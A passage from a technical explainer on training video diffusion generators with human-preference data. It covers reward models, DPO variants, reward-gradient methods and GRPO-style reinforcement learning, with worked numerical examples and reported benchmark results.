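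VideoScore2 first learned to imitate these analyses. The researchers then had it write eight answers for each video and used reinforcement learning to favour answers whose scores were close to the targets. An answer earned the full reward of 1 if all three scores matched the targets, and nothing if any score was off by two or more. Unlike LiFT's critic in its published examples, VideoScore2 writes its reasons before its scores, so the reasoning can affect them.

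On its own test set, VideoScore2 gave the exact score 44.35% of the time and came within one point 90.78% of the time. Exact scoring on a five-point scale is difficult, and its exact-score rate was about six percentage points above the previous best. But in PRISM's test, it picked the preferred video in only 58.27% of the VideoGen-RewardBench pairs, far behind VideoReward, which gives no written reasons.

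One possible cause is that VideoScore2 turns a whole-number score into a finer one by multiplying the most likely score by the probability that the model assigns to it. A 4 with a probability of 50% becomes 2.0, while a 3 with a probability of 80% becomes 2.4. A good video can therefore end up below a mediocre one if the model gives its score a lower probability.

### Scoring unfinished videos

All the reward models above need a finished video. Using them to discard bad attempts takes a lot of compute, because the generator first has to remove all the noise from every attempt and decode it to pixels. PRISM scores the noisy latent instead, so a developer can discard bad attempts early. It assumes that a network trained to remove noise from videos already represents much of what separates a good video from a bad one.

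Wu and colleagues took the first 12 layers of a pretrained video generator and left their weights unchanged. On top, they trained a small network of 21.8 million parameters to pick out the relevant features and turn them into a score. For each human comparison, they added the same level of noise to both videos and trained the network with the tie model described above, again with θ = 5. The table shows accuracy without ties on VideoGen-RewardBench. Level 0 is a clean video, and level 949 is close to pure noise.

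| Noise level | VideoReward | UnifiedReward | PRISM, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 949 | 51.74% | 50.30% | 69.87% |
| 499 | 51.87% | 52.99% | 75.78% |
| 99 | 67.81% | 75.83% | 76.81% |
| 0 | 72.38% | 77.38% | 74.12% |

PRISM predicted nearly 70% of people's choices from latents that were almost entirely noise. VideoReward and UnifiedReward had to judge noisy pictures unlike anything in their training, so it is unsurprising that they failed at high noise levels. A stronger comparison would have used the generator to estimate the finished video from each noisy latent, though this takes more computation. On clean videos, UnifiedReward was more accurate than PRISM.

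The team also used PRISM to choose the most promising of five attempts and stop the other four early. Choosing after one step cut total computing time by up to 90%, but on the generator CogVideoX-2B it worked about as well as picking at random. Choosing after ten steps raised that generator's total VBench score by 0.89 points. A random choice raised it by 0.28, which gives an idea of how much the score varies by chance.

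Leaving the generator's layers unchanged helped the reward model judge videos from other generators. When the researchers trained those layers too, the model fitted its own training videos more closely. Its accuracy rose slightly on VLRM-Bench, from 77.86% to 78.41%, but fell on VideoGen-RewardBench, from 72.93% to 63.22%.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, developed a similar model for still images, DiNa-LRM, and made its confidence depend on the noise. They used the Thurstone model, which treats a person's impression of an image as its true score plus a random error. The chance that a person prefers A to B is

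P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2s²)), with s² = 2t² + 0.01

Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal distribution, and t is the noise level from 0 to 1. If A leads by 0.5, the predicted chance that people prefer it is almost 100% on clean images, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. Without this adjustment, the model would have to learn to choose just as confidently between images that the noise has nearly erased.

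Adjusting for noise raised DiNa-LRM's average accuracy on four image benchmarks from 70.7% to 71.5%, and combining scores from three noise levels raised it to 72.5%. The best vision-language reward model reached 74.8%, but DiNa-LRM used about half as much peak memory in one training set-up. DiNa-LRM works only with generators that share its latent space, and it may miss flaws that appear only in the decoded pixels.

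The 0.01 in the formula represents the ambiguity of human judgement on clean images, and it is the same for every pair. DiNa-LRM can therefore indicate uncertainty about a pair of clean images only by giving them similar scores.

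## How can a generator learn directly from comparisons?

A reward model turns people's comparisons into scores, and the developer then trains the generator on those scores. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists drawbacks of doing this with reinforcement learning. Every update needs new samples from the generator, the developer has to run several large models at once, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, instead trains the generator directly on the comparisons.

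### Removing the score from the formula

DPO starts from the solution in the first section, in which the best generator p* multiplies each video's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(c). Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, c) = β·log(p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)) + β·log Z(c)

So every generator implies a score for each video, which is higher the more the generator favours that video compared with the reference model. Z(c) is still a sum over every possible video. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(c) is the same in both, so it cancels. If people preferred x_w (the winner) to x_l (the loser), then

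P(x_w over x_l) = σ(β·log(p*(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c)) − β·log(p*(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c)))

DPO replaces p* with p, the generator being trained, and minimises the negative logarithm of the resulting preference probability over all the pairs. This is the same loss used to train a reward model, except that the scores come from the generator's probabilities. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes DPO as fitting an implicit reward model.

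If 60 of 100 labels favour clip A over clip B, DPO gives the same shares of A as the example in the first section, without anyone having to compute a score.

But if all 100 labels favour A, the loss keeps falling as B becomes rarer, whatever the value of β. In a dataset with one final label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The effect is limited because the generator can't fit each pair separately, but the anchor is still weaker than it appears from the formula.

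### Denoising error in place of likelihood

DPO needs the probability of a finished output. A language model can compute this by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens. In a diffusion model, many sequences of noisy latents can end in the same video, so the video's probability is a sum over all of them. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) avoids this sum by applying the preference to whole denoising sequences, as Liu, Shao and colleagues explain in their survey.

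Each denoising step follows a normal distribution around the model's prediction, so a smaller squared error means a higher probability for that step. Because the function −log σ is convex, the average of the losses at separate steps is never less than the loss for the winner's average lead (Jensen's inequality). For example, if the winner leads by 0 at one noise level and by 2 at another, the losses are 0.69 and 0.13, which average 0.41, while the loss for the average lead of 1 is 0.31. Training can therefore pick one noise level at random and reduce the loss there, which lowers an upper limit on the loss for the whole sequence.

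The method also doesn't require the sequence of latents that produced a video. Adding noise to the finished video, as in ordinary training, gives an approximate intermediate latent. A variant called D3PO instead uses latents from the generator's own denoising process.

The resulting loss is

L = −E log σ(−(β/2)·[(e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref)])

Here e_w is the generator's squared error in predicting the noise in the noisy winner, and e_w,ref is the reference model's error on the same input. The other two errors are for the loser. Each training step needs four predictions and no new videos.

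Flow-DPO, which Liu and colleagues developed alongside VideoReward, adapts this loss to models that predict velocity. With the video at t = 0 and the noise at t = 1, the noise equals x_t + (1 − t)·v, so the squared noise error is (1 − t)² times the squared velocity error. Flow-DPO therefore uses velocity errors in the same formula and replaces β with β(1 − t)².

### A lower loss from a worse model

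The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two errors. In the following example, all reference errors are 1.00 and β is 20.

| Generator after training | Winner's error | Loser's error | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Better on the winner, worse on the loser | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Much better on the winner | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
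| Worse on both | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the bracket in the formula is −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10. Multiplying by −10 gives 1, and σ(1) = 0.73. In the last row, the bracket is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, which gives σ(2) = 0.88. The loss is lower even though the generator has become worse at denoising both videos, including the one people liked. It is the same as for the generator in the third row, which did improve.

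The harmful route has no limit, because the loser's error can keep rising. The winner's error can only fall to a certain level, since different videos can lead to the same noisy latent. Moving away from a bad video also doesn't necessarily bring the generator closer to a good one.

This could explain why Liu and colleagues found that too much training with Flow-DPO badly damaged the videos while scores on particular criteria improved. They don't identify a cause, and errors in the labels may also have contributed. To limit the damage, they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. They also suggest combining DPO with ordinary training on good videos. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) also reports unstable training when the researchers adjusted the whole model, so they had to use LoRA and stop early. The survey by Li and colleagues lists instability and high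 cost as common problems in applying preference objectives to video diffusion.

### Flow-DPO compared with imitation

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-DPO on an internal generator with one billion parameters. They relabelled the pairs with VideoReward instead of using the human labels directly, and the video with the higher average of VideoReward's three scores became the winner. For comparison, they trained the generator to imitate only the winners (supervised fine-tuning), and to imitate all the videos with each weighted by exp(r), where r is the video's reward. The second method is much like LiFT's.

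The table shows how often VideoReward scored the trained generator's video above the original generator's for prompts from the VideoGen-Eval collection. The last column gives the total VBench score, which was 83.19 before training.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| Reward-weighted | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.27 |
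| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

The version that follows from the derivation did badly on text alignment, with the original generator matching the prompt better in about 72% of cases. At t = 0.9, close to pure noise, the factor (1 − t)² is only 0.01, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model almost disappears. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the generator concentrate on alignment at high noise levels and exploit the reward model. They also suggest that uneven weights don't suit a network that uses the same parameters at every noise level. In a separate test of text alignment, a constant β worked better at every value they tried, although it departs from the derivation.

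Even with a constant β, the VBench total rose by only 0.22. The score for matching the prompt rose from 78.46 to 80.26, while the score for video quality fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19. But VideoReward, which was also used to choose the winners for training, rated the new model's visual quality higher 91% of the time.

Human annotators also compared the constant-β videos with videos that the original generator made from the same random noise. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues report that these judgements confirmed the improvement. The human comparison didn't include the imitation methods, so the evidence that Flow-DPO beats them comes from automatic scores.

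A second experiment supports learning from losers. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the generator VideoCrafter2 on the same set of pairs in two ways. Imitating the winners lowered its VBench total from 80.44 to 78.78, while their version of DPO, which also uses the losers, raised it to 81.93.

### Choosing pairs without annotators

VideoDPO gets its comparisons from a formula called OmniScore instead of from people. The generator makes four videos for each of 10,000 human-written prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. OmniScore covers the sharpness and beauty of the frames, consistency, flicker, smoothness, the amount of motion and the match with the prompt.

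This choice gave a VBench total of 81.93, compared with 81.32 for using every possible pair. But discarding the quarter of pairs whose scores differed least lowered the total to 81.42, perhaps because this also removed their prompts.

The researchers also gave some pairs more weight:

w = (f_max / √(f_w·f_l))^α

Here f_w and f_l are the frequencies of the two videos' scores in the whole collection, f_max is the frequency of the most common score, and α sets the strength of the effect. If both scores are a quarter as common as the most common one and α is 1, the pair counts four times as much. The formula gives more weight to pairs with rare scores in order to emphasise clear differences, but two excellent videos with almost the same unusual score would also get a high weight.

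Liu, Wu and colleagues report that the weighting raised the total VBench score from 80.89 to 81.93. But their results for weaker weighting and for fewer videos per prompt are hard to rely on. All three VBench scores without weighting are identical to those for two videos per prompt, and those for half-strength weighting are identical to those for three videos, so one set may be a copying error.

The VBench total rose even though scores for movement fell. For VideoCrafter2, motion smoothness fell from 97.73 to 92.18 and dynamic degree from 42.50 to 32.64, while the score for multiple objects rose from 40.66 to 52.29 and the score for scenes from 55.29 to 71.07. Since the researchers modelled OmniScore on VBench, a higher VBench total is weak evidence that people would prefer the results. PickScore, which predicts human preferences for still images, stayed at 20.65. VideoDPO makes preference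 pairs easy to produce, but it still relies on a handwritten formula to define which video is better.

### What a label for a whole video leaves out

Wu, Kag and colleagues trained their generator on human comparisons and found that its videos had less movement as a result. They made two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts and asked annotators to choose the better one. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs. In a typical pair, one clip was clean but nearly still, while the other had the requested movement but also distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators often chose the clean one.

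The researchers call this a motion bias, but the annotators may simply have followed their instructions, which asked them to consider the match with the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time, but not the amount of movement. Choosing a clean, still clip also doesn't show that they liked its stillness. A single label covers every difference between two videos, so DPO makes everything that sets the chosen video apart more likely, including its stillness.

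To separate movement from other qualities, the researchers made both videos in a pair from the same real one. They mixed it with two different samples of noise:

x = (1 − η)·x_real + η·noise, with η between 0.65 and 0.8

The generator then removed the noise from each mixture. Each mixture kept enough of the original for both results to share its layout and movement, though details such as hands could differ. Both videos in a pair needed the same η. When the values differed, the generator quickly reached a low DPO loss without making better videos, probably because it had learned to recognise the amount of noise.

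Aligned pairs preserved more of the movement, but the generator improved less in other respects. One reason is that the two videos share large areas without faults. To study this, the researchers blurred the middle of 5,195 photographs and had the image generator FLUX.1-dev predict the velocity for the original and blurred versions. Its error was higher for the blurred version even in the untouched areas, and the gap grew with the blur. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so in those areas training pushes the generator away from the loser more strongly than it pulls it towards the winner. DPO can therefore make the generator worse at parts of the picture that had no faults, much as in the last row of the error example.

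DenseDPO reduces this problem by labeling each one-second segment separately. The two videos in a pair show the same movement at the same time, so annotators can compare them second by second. In more than 60% of pairs, each video was better in at least one segment, so a single label would have been wrong for part of the clip. The loss adds up the differences in error across segments, using each segment's label, and ignores ties.

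The table gives results on 419 prompts that call for human action. The first three columns are VBench scores, and the last is a score from VisionReward.

| Training | Image quality | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.26 | 93.56 | 83.69 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 61.20 | 97.43 | 72.55 | 0.355 |
| Aligned pairs, one label | 59.84 | 97.11 | 79.95 | 0.347 |
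| DenseDPO | 61.52 | 97.33 | 84.73 | 0.359 |

DenseDPO kept the gains of ordinary DPO without the loss of movement. In a human study with 128 other prompts, participants also saw clearly more movement in DenseDPO's videos than in ordinary DPO's, and rated the two about equally in other respects. DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but the labelling took about as long.

More careful annotation doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers reduced the segment labels to one majority label per pair, the results were about the same as with ordinary labels for aligned pairs. Wrong labels lowered quality more than missing ones. On the 128 prompts, VisionReward's visual quality score was 0.376 with all the labels, 0.305 with half of them, and 0.250 with 40% of them reversed.

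Short segments also made AI labels more useful. OpenAI's o3 matched human choices on only 53% of pairs when it judged whole five-second videos, but on 71% when it compared one-second segments and the majority of those judgments decided the result. Training on its labels for 55,000 pairs gave results close to those from training on the 10,000 human-labelled pairs. Visual quality was 0.368, and text alignment was 0.842 instead of 0.863. But o3 failed to interpret complex movements such as cartwheels, which last longer than a second.

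Because both videos in an aligned pair move in the same way, the labels contain no information about how much movement people want. DenseDPO can preserve the generator's existing amount of movement, but it can't learn from these pairs that a prompt needs more movement. More recent methods also use finer comparisons. According to Li and colleagues, PhysHPO aims to make movement more physically plausible by comparing videos at several levels of detail and automatically selecting high-quality real videos.

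### Repeating the comparison as the generator changes

In all these experiments, the researchers collected the videos before training began. As the generator improves, its mistakes change, and the old pairs may not contain the new mistakes. *IPO* (Yang, Tan and Li, 2025) therefore collects new pairs in each round. The generator makes several videos per prompt, a critic trained on human judgements picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the generator on these pairs. The updated generator then makes the videos for the next round.

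They add two imitation terms to the DPO loss, one for the winners with a weight of 0.2 and one for real videos with a weight of 0.1. The term for winners penalises the generator for getting worse at both videos in a pair. In a test with CogVideoX-2B, one round raised the VBench total from 80.91 to 81.17 without real videos and to 81.69 with them. Training on real videos alone lowered it to 80.63. This result makes it less likely that real videos explained LiFT's gains on the same generator, a question LiFT had left open.

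The generator from each round also becomes the reference model for the next. Suppose 60% of people prefer clip A to clip B, the generator starts by making both equally often, and β is 1. After one round, A makes up 60% of the output. Each later round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, so A reaches 69% after the second round and 77% after the third. Three rounds with a β of 1 have the same effect as one round with a β of one third.

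Over three rounds, the VBench total for CogVideoX-2B rose from 80.91 to 81.69, 82.42 and 82.74. In a fourth round with the same critic, it fell to 82.33. When Yang and colleagues also updated the critic, the total rose to 82.91. The direction of these changes fits the idea that a fixed critic becomes less reliable as the generator changes, but the differences are small. For comparison, choosing videos at random in the PRISM experiment changed the same generator's total by 0.28.

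A more accurate critic also made surprisingly little difference to the VBench total. On 1,000 newly annotated videos, the team's critic matched human preferences 81.33% of the time, compared with 68.44% for the best of three existing reward models. The generator scored 81.54 after DPO training on the critic's labels and 81.31 after training on the reward model's.

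## How is the generator trained on a reward score?

IPO's critic scores new videos in every round, but DPO then uses only which of two videos scored higher. Other methods train the generator on the score itself. Reward-gradient methods calculate how each part of a video would have to change to raise the score, and adjust the generator accordingly. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. It has the generator try several times and makes the higher-scoring videos more likely.

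### Following the score back into the generator

A reward model is usually a neural network, so it can supply more than a score. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, also gives the derivative of the score with respect to every colour value in the video. This derivative is the amount by which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The decoder and the generator are networks too, so the chain rule extends the calculation to the generator's weights θ:

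∂R/∂θ = ∂R/∂video · ∂video/∂latent · ∂latent/∂θ

The program then moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the score R.

Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) argue in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* that gradients suit video particularly well. The score is one number however long the clip is, while the gradient has one number for every colour value, or about 224 million for the 81-frame clip in the first section. They trained a generator for 100 steps at several resolutions, using either their gradient method, VADER, or DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method Black and colleagues developed for images. VADER's advantage over DDPO grew with the resolution.

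The main obstacle is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer and the generator runs 20 to 50 times to make one video. Checkpointing stores only the latent at the start of each denoising step and recomputes the rest when needed, which takes longer. Truncation backpropagates through only the last K steps and treats everything before them as fixed. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, reports how each extra step affected resource use and results. Before fine-tuning, the model's total score on VBench-2.0 was 52.99.

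| Denoising steps with a gradient (K) | Peak memory per GPU | VBench-2.0 total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 GB | 53.16 |
| 2 | 63 GB | 54.36 |
| 3 | 69 GB | 55.05 |
| 4 | 75 GB | 55.38 |

Three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the gain with one step could be due to chance. Early denoising steps set the layout of a scene and later ones refine its details, so a gradient through the last step alone contains no information about how the layout affected the score. Because all steps share the same weights, the update still changes how the model behaves at early steps, which may or may not help.

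### Shortcuts for video

InstructVideo, from December 2023, saves computation by treating training as editing. Yuan and colleagues added noise to a real clip and had the generator restore it in 12 steps instead of the usual 20. Only the last step received a gradient. HPSv2, a reward model for still images, scored four of the clip's 16 frames, one picked at random from each quarter.

Scoring the frames more densely made movement less continuous. Even with only four frames scored, weighting them equally made objects twitch and colours jitter, so frame g gets a weight of exp(−|g − 8|), counting from 0. The reward therefore applies almost entirely to the middle of the clip. Frame 8 has full weight, frame 6 has 14%, and no frame in the first or last quarter has more than 2%.

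InstructVideo raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.2506 to 0.2717 on prompts about the same animals as in training. A reward-weighted method similar to LiFT's reached 0.2550, and DDPO reached 0.2511. Human evaluators judged InstructVideo's picture quality better than the original generator's in 75.5% of comparisons and worse in 9.0%. However, there were only two evaluators, both with research experience in generative models.

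T2V-Turbo avoids the long chain of denoising steps. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, trained a consistency model, which learns to jump from any noisy latent straight to a finished one. During this training, the student network makes such jumps from two points on the same denoising path, and the loss penalises differences between the results. The researchers decoded one of these results, scored it, and added the scores to the loss:

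L = L_consistency − β_img·R_img − β_vid·R_vid

The gradient passes through a single run of the generator, so no truncation is needed. R_img is the total HPSv2.1 score of six random frames. R_vid comes from a model that measures how well a whole video matches a text, but that had not been trained on human preferences. Both scores apply to the output of a single step, whereas the finished model uses four or eight steps to make the videos that people see.

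The four-step videos had a total VBench score of 81.01, compared with 80.44 for the original VideoCrafter2, which used 50 steps. Trained without the rewards, the same four-step model scored 73.97. Human annotators also preferred the four-step videos to the original model's on a set of 700 prompts.

VADER uses truncation with K = 1, decodes only a random sample of the frames, and uses LoRA instead of training the whole network. Training took about 12 hours on two 48 GB graphics cards, and the code can run on a single 16 GB card. The table shows rewards on the training prompts. The aesthetic score runs from 1 to 10, and the action score is the probability that a video classifier assigns to the requested action.

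| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | Action score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.61 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| DDPO | 4.63 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 4.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| VADER | 7.31 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The aesthetic gain carried over to new prompts, where the score rose from 4.49 to 7.12. VADER learned faster than DDPO and DPO, but those methods had barely improved by the end of the comparison, so the results don't show how well they would do with more training. In a human study with 100 responses per question, 79% preferred VADER's picture quality to the original generator's, and 61% found that its videos matched the prompt better. The 61% result is only just outside the range expected by chance.

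VADER can use any differentiable network as a reward, including networks unrelated to preferences. Prabhudesai and colleagues used an object detector to train a generator to stop showing books, and it showed blankets or bread instead. They used an action classifier to train another generator to show "a person eating donuts". The classifier often confused the original videos with baking cookies. After training, the donuts had sprinkles, which made them easier to tell from cookies.

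### What image rewards do to movement

An image reward averaged over frames, like CLIP similarity, is highest for a clip that repeats its best frame. Prabhudesai and colleagues considered this risk but did not see it happen, and they suggest that the generator's original training protects against it. However, participants in their human study were asked about quality and match with the prompt, not movement.

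Li, Feng and colleagues tested each reward separately on fast versions of two generators. The table gives the dynamic degree.

| Rewards in training | ModelScope version | VideoCrafter2 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.11 | 42.50 |
| Image reward only | 38.33 | 47.50 |
| Video reward only | 55.00 | 25.00 |
| Both | 66.39 | 49.17 |

The image reward reduced movement in one model and increased it in the other. The video reward, which was different for each model, had the opposite effect in each. None of these rewards measures how much a video should move, so any change in movement is a side effect that developers can't predict from the reward. The only safe approach is to measure movement separately during training.

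### Questions instead of a learned preference

*Diffusion-DRF* uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model whose weights stay fixed, as its critic instead of a reward model trained on preferences. The same model judged mazes poorly in the Wan-R1 experiment, where it gave a score for the whole task. In *Diffusion-DRF*, it answers more specific questions.

A language model first breaks a caption into objects, people, attributes and interactions. It then writes yes-or-no questions about a video's match with the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. The critic answers the questions in advance and briefly explains each answer. To answer those about plausibility and visual quality, it watches a real video with the same caption. The researchers kept only examples for which every answer was "yes", leaving 5,077 videos with 24,252 questions.

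During training, the generator makes a new video for the caption, and the critic receives ten of the video's 49 frames. For questions about plausibility and visual quality, the critic also receives ten frames of the real video. The loss is the same kind used to train LiFT's critic, averaged over the words of the stored answer. LiFT used it to fit the critic to human answers, whereas here it is used to update the generator's weights until the critic assigns high probability to the stored answers.

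The table compares the method with others on the same generator. Flow-GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning described below, and the methods in the next two rows use reward gradients.

| Training | VBench-2.0 total | Creativity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 |
| Flow-DPO | 50.27 | 46.77 | 54.78 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 | 44.71 | 54.37 |
| PickScore, an image reward | 49.62 | 35.97 | 51.13 |
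| VideoReward | 53.55 | 49.64 | 54.26 |
| One yes-or-no question | 53.70 | 52.70 | 55.61 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.85 |

Every method improved the physics score, but all except Diffusion-DRF lowered creativity. Diffusion-DRF's developers ran the competing methods themselves, only once each. In a separate study, human raters also preferred Diffusion-DRF's videos to the original generator's.

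The improvement depends heavily on real videos that match the captions. The total was 53.15 without real videos and 53.06 with real videos from other captions, both close to the untrained model's 52.99. Simply imitating the matching videos gave 53.42, so the gain doesn't come from copying them. The content of the explanations also mattered. Training on the yes-or-no answers alone gave 53.30, while using explanations from other examples lowered the total to 52.47.

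Diffusion-DRF needs no human comparisons because its researchers wrote the objective as instructions for generating questions. A vision-language model then determines what counts as a plausible movement or a sharp picture. This approach suits faults that most people recognise, but the generator cannot learn which of two flawless clips viewers prefer, because the training data doesn't record such preferences.

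### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains agents that take a series of actions, and denoising is such a series. At each step, the generator receives a noisy latent, the prompt and the time, and makes a small change to the latent. It receives a reward only when the video is finished.

Most reinforcement learning requires some randomness, so that the learner can try different actions and find out which work better. A flow model has none after the start, because the same initial noise always leads to the same video. Flow-GRPO, introduced in 2025, solves this by adding a random nudge to each step. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, call it the first successful use of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in visual generation. In simplified form, a step becomes

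x_next = x_t + v·Δt + σ·√Δt·z

Here v is the predicted velocity, Δt the length of the step, z fresh random noise, and σ the size of the nudge. The extra noise alone would change the distribution of the finished videos, so the full method also corrects the velocity.

Each move now has a probability that is easy to compute. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

−‖move − v·Δt‖² / (2σ²Δt)

Suppose the network predicts a move of 0.10 for one number in the latent, the nudge has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the actual move is 0.13. The log-likelihood of that move, ignoring the constant term, is −0.5. If training changes the prediction to 0.12, the log-likelihood rises to −0.06, and the same move becomes about 1.56 times as likely.

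For each prompt, the generator makes a group of videos and a reward model scores them. GRPO turns each score r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of the moves that led to videos with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. To prevent large jumps, the loss for each move is

−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

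where ρ is the ratio of the move's new probability to its old one. If ε is 0.2, a move that led to a good video gets no further encouragement once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. In the example above, the factor of 1.56 is already past that limit.

The calculation never differentiates the reward, so the reward could come from a person, a commercial model that returns only a number, or a program such as the one that tracked figures through mazes for Wan-R1.

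According to Liu, He and Li, Flow-GRPO raised an image generator's accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes. Its accuracy at writing text in pictures rose from 59% to 92%. A program can check the results of both tasks, so these gains are little evidence of how well the method handles matters of taste. DanceGRPO, also from 2025, applies the same kind of update to video as well as images.

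In the Diffusion-DRF comparison, Flow-GRPO lowered Wan's total score on VBench-2.0 by more than two points, although its physics score rose six points. The result comes from one run by a competing team, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for video. But a method that succeeds on images with checkable answers won't necessarily improve a video generator.

### Small differences with full weight

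Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect that matters for subjective preferences. The table illustrates it with two groups of four videos, one with rewards that are far apart and one with rewards that are almost the same.

| Video | Reward, varied group | Reward, similar group | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
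| 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.34 |

The standard deviation is 0.224 in the varied group and 0.0112 in the similar one. Each difference from the mean is also 20 times smaller in the similar group, so dividing it by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in both groups.

If the rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, the gap of 0.6 in the varied group predicts that 64.6% of people prefer the best video to the worst. The gap of 0.03 in the similar group predicts 50.7%, which is nearly an even split, yet GRPO trains the generator equally strongly on both groups.

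If the advantages served as the scores in the penalised objective from the first section, with β = 1, the odds of the best video against the worst would rise by a factor of e^2.68, or about 14.6, in both groups. With the raw rewards, the factor would be 1.82 in the varied group and 1.03 in the similar one.

Subtracting the mean is harmless because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. But the size of the gap between two scores predicts how many people will prefer the higher-scoring video, and dividing by each group's own standard deviation removes that information. The division also spreads apart the scores of equally good videos, which VideoReward's training on ties had pulled together.

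The problem grows as the generator improves. When all the videos in a group are good, their scores differ little, and the TasteRoute annotators agreed least about such videos. Small errors in the reward model may then determine which videos get a positive advantage. A developer could reduce the effect by dividing by the same standard deviation for all prompts, or by skipping groups whose scores barely differ. But if some prompts naturally produce a wider range of scores, a shared divisor gives them more influence, which is one reason to normalise each group separately.

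To train more efficiently, some variants of GRPO change how they handle groups of videos with similar scores. SuperFlow makes more videos for prompts whose rewards vary widely and fewer for the rest. VGPO adds a term based on the absolute reward, so that groups with similar scores still provide a training signal.

### Credit for steps and regions

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage. If a video is well composed but shows a deformed hand, the steps that arranged the scene get the same credit as those that drew the fingers. By early 2026, Liu, He and Li had counted more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO, and many of them try to assign credit more accurately.

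A flow model can estimate the finished result from any intermediate latent, so DenseGRPO scores these estimates and credits each step with the change in score. If the estimates score 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55 in turn, the three steps between them receive 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05, which add up to the total improvement of 0.35. On images, DenseGRPO reached a PickScore of 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO. The method relies on the reward model scoring early estimates reasonably well, even though they differ from the finished pictures it was trained on.

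TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO instead start several continuations from the same intermediate latent. The results share everything up to that point, so any difference in their rewards must come from the later steps. Sharing the early steps also saves computation. Liu, He and Li report that BranchGRPO improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO with 55% less training time. G²RPO adds randomness at only one randomly chosen step per round, so differences between videos with the same starting noise must come from that step.

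Euphonium combines reinforcement learning with reward gradients. As the generator makes a video, a reward model scores the noisy latent, and the gradient of that score steers each step towards a higher reward. On text-to-video tasks, training converged 1.66 times as fast. The method needs a reward model that can score noisy latents, as PRISM does.

These methods divide the credit by time, but each score still covers the whole picture. A reward gradient also shows where in the picture a change would matter. Diffusion-DRF tested this by damaging a small part of each of 200 videos with blur, noise or a short freeze. The damaged parts made up about 10% of the video but received 25% of the gradient, or 2.5 times their share of the video. When the critic's target was only "yes" or "no", they received 1.3 times their share. Most of the gradient still fell on undamaged parts, so even this method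 locates faults only roughly.

### Reinforcement learning without the denoising path

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, argue that Flow-GRPO's random steps make training unnecessarily noisy. When a video gets a high reward, Flow-GRPO reinforces every nudge on the way to it, including nudges that happened to point away from the final result. Their method ignores the path. It takes the finished video, adds new noise, and uses a weighted form of the ordinary training loss:

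L = ½·E[r·‖v − v_target‖² + β·‖v − v_anchor‖²]

The target is the velocity that ordinary training would use for this video, and the anchor can be the original generator's prediction. A positive r pulls the prediction towards the video, much as LiFT's weighting does. Unlike LiFT's weights, which are always positive, r can also be negative, which pushes the prediction away from a poor video.

Pushing away can get out of hand, as it can in DPO. If r is −1.34 and β is 1, the two weights add up to −0.34. For that video taken alone, the loss then keeps falling as the prediction moves further away. DiffusionNFT, which Choi and colleagues show to be a special case of their method, avoids this by replacing β with b − r, where b is a positive constant. The weights then always add up to b, and for a single video the best prediction is

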